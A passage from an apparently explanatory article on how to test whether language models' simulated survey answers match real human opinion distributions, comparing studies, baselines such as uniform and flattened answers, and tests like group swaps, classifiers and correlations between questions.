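Two further results still suggest that spread accounts for much of the gain. When Suh and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 only on each group's most popular answer, its distance fell from 0.173 to 0.163. Training on the full shares brought it down to 0.106. Most of the improvement therefore required the full shares, though these also contain information about the less popular options.

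The chat version of the same model began at 0.308 because it put most of its probability on one letter, such as A. Training brought it to 0.109, an improvement of 0.199. Replacing its original answers with uniform ones would have achieved 0.130 of that improvement.

### Naming the wrong group

Suh and colleagues tested whether their models had learned differences between groups by naming one group in the prompt and comparing the model's answers with those of another group. If training had only taught the model to give the same better-shaped answer distribution for every group, changing the named group wouldn't affect the fit. If the model had learned about the groups, its answers should fit a group best when the prompt names that group, and fit worse the more the named group's real opinions differ from that group's.

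Suppose two groups split 15, 45, 30, 10 percent and 10, 30, 45, 15 percent across four ordered answers. A model that gives the average of the two, whichever group the prompt names, has a Wasserstein similarity of 0.95 with each. A model that reproduces each group's distribution exactly scores 1.00 when the prompt names the right group and 0.90 when it names the wrong one. With the right group named, the two models' scores differ by only 0.05, but naming the wrong group lowers the second model's score by 0.10 and doesn't change the first's.

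People's answers in OpinionQA differ more as the gap in their education widens. After training, Llama 2 reproduced a similar pattern across six levels of education, although its training data included only two of them. It hadn't shown the pattern before training. Suh and colleagues found similar results for age, party and ideology, but the model poorly predicted the answers of people in the "other" racial category.

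This is good evidence that training taught the model some real group differences. How much it learned is unclear, because Suh and colleagues show the distances as shaded grids without numbers.

### Naming the wrong country

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report scores for a similar control in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained seven models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries and tested them on new countries, new questions or both. In the control, they replaced the country in the prompt with another chosen at random.

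According to the results caption, the control tests the same trained model and changes only the prompts, which name the wrong country. A later passage describes the control model as "trained to simulate" the general pattern of answers, which could mean that the training data also had scrambled countries. The caption is probably right, since it is more explicit.

The table gives the average similarity, defined as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. The last column shows how much of the gain from training remains when the prompt names the wrong country.

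| Model | Before training | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 47% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 | 51% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 68% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 70% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 82% |
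| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 90% |

After training, all seven models score between 0.786 and 0.796 when given the wrong country, however well they did before. Giving them the right country raises their scores by 0.015 to 0.037, compared with at most 0.014 before training, so the models did become more sensitive to the country. Cao and colleagues write that the wrong country lowered the trained models' scores by 16.7 per cent on average, but the averages in their table fall by only about 2 to 5 per cent.

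The gain that remains when the country is wrong doesn't come only from the shape of the answer distribution. Countries agree on many questions, so a model that has learned how people in general answer a question will score fairly well for any of them. The average answer of the training countries would be a useful comparison. Cao and colleagues report a similarity of only about 0.51 for it on questions from the training set, below every untrained model in the table. That is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that an average over countries matched most countries better than each model did.

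Part of the gain also depends on the order of the answer options. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the options, the average score of the trained Llama 3 Instruct fell from 0.823 to 0.782, slightly more than it fell when the prompt named the wrong country. The drop is small compared with the effect of training, as they note, but it suggests that the model had partly learned which positions people tend to choose.

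Their second metric can't distinguish a matching shape from knowledge of the population either. They call it the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance, but Łajewska and colleagues found that the code compares the shares as plain numbers, without using which option each belongs to. The mirror-image answer to the example question contains the same four shares as people's answers, so it would get a perfect distance of 0.

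Łajewska and colleagues' reproduction of one of these models gives better evidence of learning. The share of questions on which the model's top option matched people's rose from 37 to 54 per cent. Flattening can't explain this rise, because it never changes the top option. Learning which answer positions are popular could explain some of it, but the model had clearly learned more than how widely to spread its answers.

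### Do survey-trained models behave differently elsewhere?

Training on OpinionQA lowered a model's survey distance from 0.22 to 0.13 but made no discernible difference to its answers to open questions. Jo asked the model eight of these questions, including its thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 replies to each. If training had changed the opinions the model expresses, the replies should have changed too. Jo trained only the probabilities of the answer letters and thinks this is why the free text stayed the same.

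The test was small and relied on reading the replies for general trends, so it could have missed modest changes. The training did lower accuracy on other multiple-choice questions in almost all of the 15 MMLU exam subjects that Jo shows, perhaps because the model had become less sure which letter to choose.

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with a different kind of training. They trained separate versions of several models on World Values Survey questions and answers for ten cultures, then asked each version to judge in free text whether messages were offensive. After training, the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose from 23.8 to 27.2 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 30.0 to 28.0 for the instruction-tuned version.

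The rise in the base model may have little to do with culture. Its share of unusable replies fell from 20 to 15 per cent, and Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that training had mainly made the models better at following instructions. The version for a given culture was often not the best at judging that culture's messages. On average, it reached 76 per cent of the best version's score in the instruction-tuned Llama and 92 per cent in a Qwen model.

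Neither experiment shows that better survey scores carry over to ordinary use. Cao and colleagues do not claim this for their models, which they describe as suitable only for predicting survey answers.

### The warning against optimising the score

Santurkar and colleagues say that OpinionQA is not a benchmark to be "indiscriminately optimized". They want it to help developers understand a model's behaviour and help users report groups that the model misrepresents.

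Their reasons concern the effects of a model that really did match people. For example, a model that adapts well to each group could deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. The methods above add a different reason, which is that optimising the score may not make a model match people any better in what it tells users.

The research literature doesn't appear to document any developer deliberately gaming one of these scores. The researchers who changed temperatures or trained on surveys did so openly, to predict people's answers better. But the problem can arise without any intent to deceive, because a team that tries several prompts and temperatures and keeps the highest score will use some of these methods without noticing.

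## Which tests would a uniform answer fail?

Flattening a model's answers or giving them a stock shape can raise its similarity score, but other tests are harder to pass this way. A uniform answer never changes, so it fails any test of whether a model's answers vary as people's do. Researchers have proposed several such tests, which detect different faults and require different human data.

### Does the spread follow people's?

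The simplest test needs only published percentages. A researcher calculates the normalised entropy of people's answers and of the model's answers to each question, then checks whether the two rise and fall together. A uniform answer fails because its entropy is 1 on every question, as does a model that always picks A, whose entropy is always 0. The base models in the census study failed this test after order averaging.

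A model can match the average spread of people's answers without matching the spread on each question. If people's entropy is 0.1 on one question and 0.9 on another, a model with 0.5 on both has the right average but the wrong entropy on each question. Williams and colleagues compared average variance on the World Values Survey. Phi-3-mini's answers were far less varied than people's when it was told to answer as a member of a group, while the versions trained on Reddit posts often gave more varied answers than people did.

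Many instruction-tuned models vary their answers too little to match a human distribution of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered 20 OpinionQA questions as five described respondents per question, 50 times for each of the 100 combinations. In 57 combinations it gave the same answer every time, and the average entropy was 9 per cent of the maximum. A real person would also mostly repeat an answer, so low entropy is a fault only if each description stands for many people who disagree. A fairer comparison would pool the answers of all the described respondents before calculating the entropy.

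Entropy also doesn't depend on which option is popular, so the mirror-image answer to the example question passes perfectly. Flattening a confident model's answers by a fixed amount doesn't help it pass, because its answers to all four-option questions would then have the same entropy as the flattened answer of 15, 55, 15 and 15 per cent, which is 0.85.

### Can a classifier tell the model from people?

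An earlier version of the census paper contains a much stricter test based on whole questionnaires. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had each model answer the 25 census questions in sequence. Each prompt summarised the answers so far, and the researchers drew the next answer at random from the model's probabilities. Because of the cost, they used only models with public weights, collecting 100,000 questionnaires from each. They then mixed these with the records of 100,000 real people and trained a classifier to tell the two apart.

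The classifier was right more than 97 per cent of the time for every model, whatever its size and whether or not it was instruction-tuned. Guessing would be right half the time. With equal numbers of real and artificial records, an accuracy of a means that the total variation distance between the two sets of questionnaires is at least

TV ≥ 2a − 1

An accuracy of 97 per cent therefore puts the distance at 0.94 or more, out of a maximum of 1.

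The test is harsh because small errors add up over many questions. Suppose people split 60:40 on each of 25 unrelated yes-or-no questions and a model splits 50:50. The best possible classifier would be right 55 per cent of the time from one question and 69 per cent from all 25. A model with modest errors everywhere could therefore fail almost as badly as one that answers at random. The accuracy also doesn't show which flaw the classifier detected, whether wrong shares, a favourite letter or impossible combinations of answers. Low accuracy would be hard to interpret too, since a weak classifier can miss real differences.

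The researchers repeated the classifier test with 12 questions from a 2016 American election survey and again got more than 97 per cent. Argyle and colleagues had earlier reported that GPT-3's answers to the same questions correlated with one another much as people's did. But GPT-3 had the easier task of predicting one missing answer from a real respondent's other answers, whereas the models in the classifier test had to generate every answer and saw only their own earlier ones.

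The classifier needs individual people's records, because percentages for each question aren't enough.

### Do answers to different questions go together?

A model can match the distribution of answers to every question and still misrepresent how those answers are related. Suppose 45 per cent of people support both of two policies, 45 per cent support neither, 5 per cent support only the first and 5 per cent only the second. Each policy then has 50 per cent support, and the correlation between the two answers is 0.8. A uniform answer matches both 50:50 splits, so its similarity is 1.00 on any measure. But if it answers each question independently, each of the four combinations makes up 25 per cent of its answers, and the correlation is 0.

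Williams and colleagues built a test around such correlations. They took the average answer of each of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives, to 175 World Values Survey questions with ordered answers. For every pair of questions, they calculated whether groups with a higher average on one also had a higher average on the other. This gives 15,225 correlations for people and as many for a model. They then compared the two lists, using one measure for the pattern and another for the size of the errors:

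| Source of the answers | Correlation with people's pattern | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini told to answer as each group | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Phi-3-mini trained on each group's Reddit posts | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| People's averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One random half of respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Both methods did only slightly better than shuffling. The versions trained on Reddit posts were closer to people than the prompted model was on single questions, but further from them in the pattern of correlations. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, the trained versions' correlation with people's pattern fell to −0.018, while the prompted model's rose to 0.240. These results come from one small model, so they don't show how well a larger one would do.

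A uniform answer gives every group the same average, so the correlation across groups is undefined and the answer gets no score. Flattening a model's answers can't improve its score either, because mixing in a fixed share of the uniform answer moves every group's average the same fraction of the way to the middle of the scale, and a correlation doesn't change when all the values shift and shrink together. For the same reason, the test can't detect a position bias that moves every group's average equally.

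The test also relies on group averages, because the researchers sampled each answer separately and could not follow simulated individuals across questions. Two countries can differ in the same direction on two questions even if the answers are unrelated among the people within each country. Williams and colleagues suggest letting each answer depend on the previous ones, which would allow a comparison between individuals but require individual survey records.

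### Answers that fit together too well

When models fill in whole questionnaires, their answers tend to be too consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on 68 questionnaire items and compared the correlations between items with those in real respondents' answers. The best model scored 0.81 and the median model 0.74. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that uses no language model and draws artificial answers using correlations estimated from data, scored 0.95. The models' answers also varied only about half as much as people's on two of the questionnaires, and traits that are distinct in people merged into one.

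A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), reports an average correlation between items of 0.36 in the median language model and 0.22 in people. The median for what it calls decision models was 0.28, much closer to the human figure. Most of these models still failed to separate the questionnaires' topics, because their correlations followed a single general direction. A test therefore has to compare which items correlate with each other, since the average correlation can look right when the pattern is wrong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a similar result for simulated philosophers, whose views were too strongly correlated across questions.

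Averaging tends to help on single questions but hurts here. When *Plausible but Not Valid* combined the answers of all 37 models, the combination scored 0.56 overall for realism, lower than any individual model, because averaging had removed the differences between respondents.

### The right favourite, and a harder baseline

RADIUS, a set of tests by Łajewska and colleagues, compares how the model and people rank the options, as well as measuring the usual distances. The main ranking test checks whether the model's top option is also people's most common answer. To avoid penalizing a model over a near tie, the researchers resample people's answers 1,000 times and accept any option whose margin of error overlaps with that of the most common answer. A second test compares the full order of the options.

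Ranking tests check the order of the options but, unlike distances, ignore the size of the gaps between them. If people split 51:49, a model that splits 99:1 in the same direction has a perfect ranking. Flattening an answer preserves its order, so the flattened answer passes if the original did. A fully uniform answer has no top option, so its result depends on how the software breaks ties. In one survey, the uniform answer matched people's favourite on only 8 per cent of questions, fewer than random answers did, probably because the tie-breaking rule kept picking an unpopular option.

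Łajewska and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's simulated respondents with three guesses that ignore the questions: a uniform answer, random shares and a bell-shaped answer. They drew the characters Claude played from three sources, and the table gives Claude's best result on each measure, which slightly favours Claude.

| Survey | Distance: uniform | Distance: random | Distance: bell-shaped | Distance: Claude | Right favourite: bell-shaped | Right favourite: Claude |
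|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.254 | 0.386 | 0.252 | 0.31 | 45% | 77% |
| Pew, family | 0.408 | 0.492 | 0.380 | 0.49 | 39% | 48% |
| Pew, politics | 0.331 | 0.454 | 0.306 | 0.28 | 36% | 65% |
| Pew, biomedical issues and food | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 36% | 77% |

By total variation distance, the bell-shaped guess beat the other two guesses on all four surveys, and beat Claude on two. Claude identified people's most popular answer more often on every survey, although its lead on the family questions was not statistically significant. Overconfidence made Claude look worse by distance than by ranking, as it did with GPT-4's token probabilities.

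The uniform answer is therefore too weak a baseline. On the baseline-adjusted scale, the bell-shaped guess scored 7.8 on the politics survey, 7.4 on family, 2.8 on biomedical issues and food, and −0.1 on the General Social Survey. A model that scores 5 may do no better than a guess that ignores the questions, though this matters less for a model that scores 40. The bell-shaped guess also identified the most popular answer on more than a third of questions, so a ranking score needs a baseline too.

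RADIUS also includes a significance test, which a model passes on a question if chance could explain the gap between its shares and people's. Passes are rare, and Claude passed on at most 3 per cent of questions in any survey. On the biomedical and food survey, it passed on none, while the uniform answer passed on 5 per cent. The result depends heavily on sample size. On one question, people split 53, 46 and 1 per cent, and Claude's characters split 45, 54 and 1 per cent. This difference is significant with about 4,900 people and 1,000 characters, but would not be with 100 of each, so a researcher could make a model pass by simulating fewer respondents.

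For anyone who plans to act on a simulated survey, the more useful test is whether its most popular answer matches the real survey's. In the reproduction of the model trained on the World Values Survey, 21.4 per cent of all test questions had a total variation distance below 0.3 but the wrong most popular answer.

### Do the answers change with the circumstances?

Another approach asks people the same question under different conditions and checks whether the model's answers move in the same way. *Beyond Averages* uses an unpublished 2010 experiment in which 52 young Koreans saw 12 promotions for instant noodles. It compares models with people on the average answer, on the pattern of averages across the 12 promotions, and on the full distribution. These are the results for the number of packs people would buy:

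| Answer | Error in the average | Pattern across promotions | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.48 | 0 | 4.62 |
| People's overall distribution, the same for every promotion | 0.58 | 0 | 0.64 |
| People's exact average for each promotion, with no spread | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.81 |

Every baseline fails at least one of the tests. Gemini's distance is less than a third of the uniform answer's, but more than twice the distance of a guess that ignores the promotions. This guess is unusually hard to beat because the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly.

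A model can beat the uniform answer without responding to the promotions being tested, so a win over it can mean little. When asked whether they would buy any noodles, about 95 per cent of people said yes. Four models predicted a purchase under every promotion, and their Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers was 0.025, against 0.209 for the uniform answer.

Brand choice gave the best evidence of knowledge. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had a pattern correlation of 0.957, and its divergence was 0.014, compared with 0.074 for people's overall distribution. However, the prompt contained each respondent's stated preferences among the three brands, so the model didn't have to work them out.

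Changes over time can also provide a test that a uniform answer would fail. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* compared seven models with annual surveys of security professionals from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. The models' answers stayed much the same from year to year and didn't follow the changes in people's. A uniform answer would fail in the same way because it never changes. Such tests need several comparable surveys or an experiment, and a model that has memorised the published results could pass them.

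### A distance that punishes errors on rare options

The same security study shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of distance. Six models tried to reproduce the answers of 20 practitioners to questions about security alarms. Their similarity looked high when measured as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A score based on the chi-square divergence showed large mismatches for most of them. With p for people's shares and q for the model's,

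χ² = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ

score = 1/(1 + χ²)

Chi-square divides by people's share, so an error on a rare option lowers the score a lot. Suppose people split 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent and a model gives 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent. The Jensen–Shannon score is 0.96 and the chi-square score is 0.53. The last option alone accounts for 0.81 of the total χ² of 0.875. The study likewise attributes its result to the models putting too much weight on options that few practitioners chose.

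Part of the contrast comes from how the two measures are calculated, though. For two distributions that are very close, χ² is about 5.5 times the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, so the chi-square score looks lower even when no option is rare. In a sample of 20 people, a 5 per cent share is one person, and an option that nobody chose makes χ² infinite unless the model also gives it zero probability.

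A uniform answer scores poorly on chi-square mainly when very few people choose one of the options. In the example question, 10 per cent of people chose the least popular option, and the uniform answer scores 0.72. If only 1 per cent had chosen that option, the uniform answer would score below 0.15.

### Correcting a model with a few human answers

A researcher who wants an accurate survey result, and doesn't mind whether the model understands the population, can correct its errors with a small human sample. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on three questions, about daily calorie intake, living standards and the US Supreme Court. A model predicts everyone's answer from their traits, and 100 people also give their real answers. The corrected average is

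estimate = λ × (average prediction for the other people) + average over the sample of (real answer − λ × prediction)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model's predictions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The researchers choose the value that should make the estimate most precise.

Without the correction, the four ways of using the models missed the true average by 35 to 86 per cent. With it, they missed by 3 to 5 per cent. But the correction would work just as well for a model that knows nothing. If the model predicts the same value c for everybody, the formula gives

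λc + (average real answer − λc) = average real answer

The corrected estimate then depends only on the human sample, not on the model. A small error after correction is therefore no evidence that the model's answers match the population's. Krsteski and colleagues report low weights for the model, about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so their estimates relied mostly on the human answers.

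The gain in precision is a better test because a constant prediction adds none. Averaged over the three questions, the models' predictions improved precision as much as adding 1 to 7 per cent more human respondents. The largest gain on a single question was 14 per cent, for calories. With many predictions and the best weight, the gain is 1/(1 − r²) − 1, where r is the correlation between the predictions and people's real answers. A 14 per cent gain therefore implies a correlation of about 0.35, which means the predictions contained some real but limited information about individuals.

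The correction applies to the population's average but leaves each simulated answer as wrong as before. It can also increase the error for a group. In one check on calorie intake, the error fell for six of seven groups but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women.

### Four answerers

The table applies the tests to four artificial answerers that treat each question separately. The uniform answerer gives every option the same share. The position-driven answerer always picks the first option. The flattened answerer gives a fixed share to the population's most common answer on each question and splits the rest equally among all the options. The group-blind answerer gives the whole population's exact shares, whichever group the prompt names.

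The classifier is the only single test that can detect all four, and it requires individual records. A researcher with access only to published percentages can still detect all four by combining the test of spread with a test of group differences.

| Test | Uniform | Position-driven | Flattened | Group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline-adjusted score above 0 | Fails, with exactly 0 | Passes only if popular options come first | Often passes | Passes for most groups |
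| Same answers after reordering the options | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Spread follows people's | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Same favourite as people | Fails, as it has none | Passes only where the favourite comes first | Passes | Passes unless the group's favourite is unusual |
| No significant difference from people's shares | Fails unless people are evenly split | Fails unless people are nearly unanimous | Usually fails | Passes only for typical groups |
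| Averages differ between groups as people's do | Fails | Fails | Fails unless its favourites vary by group | Fails |
| Questions correlate across groups as in people | Fails | Fails | Fails unless its favourites vary by group | Fails |
| Fit worsens when the prompt names the wrong group | Fails | Fails | Fails unless its favourites vary by group | Fails |
| Classifier can't tell it from people | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails where people's answers are linked |
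| Adds precision to a human sample | Fails | Fails | Fails unless its favourites vary by group | Fails |
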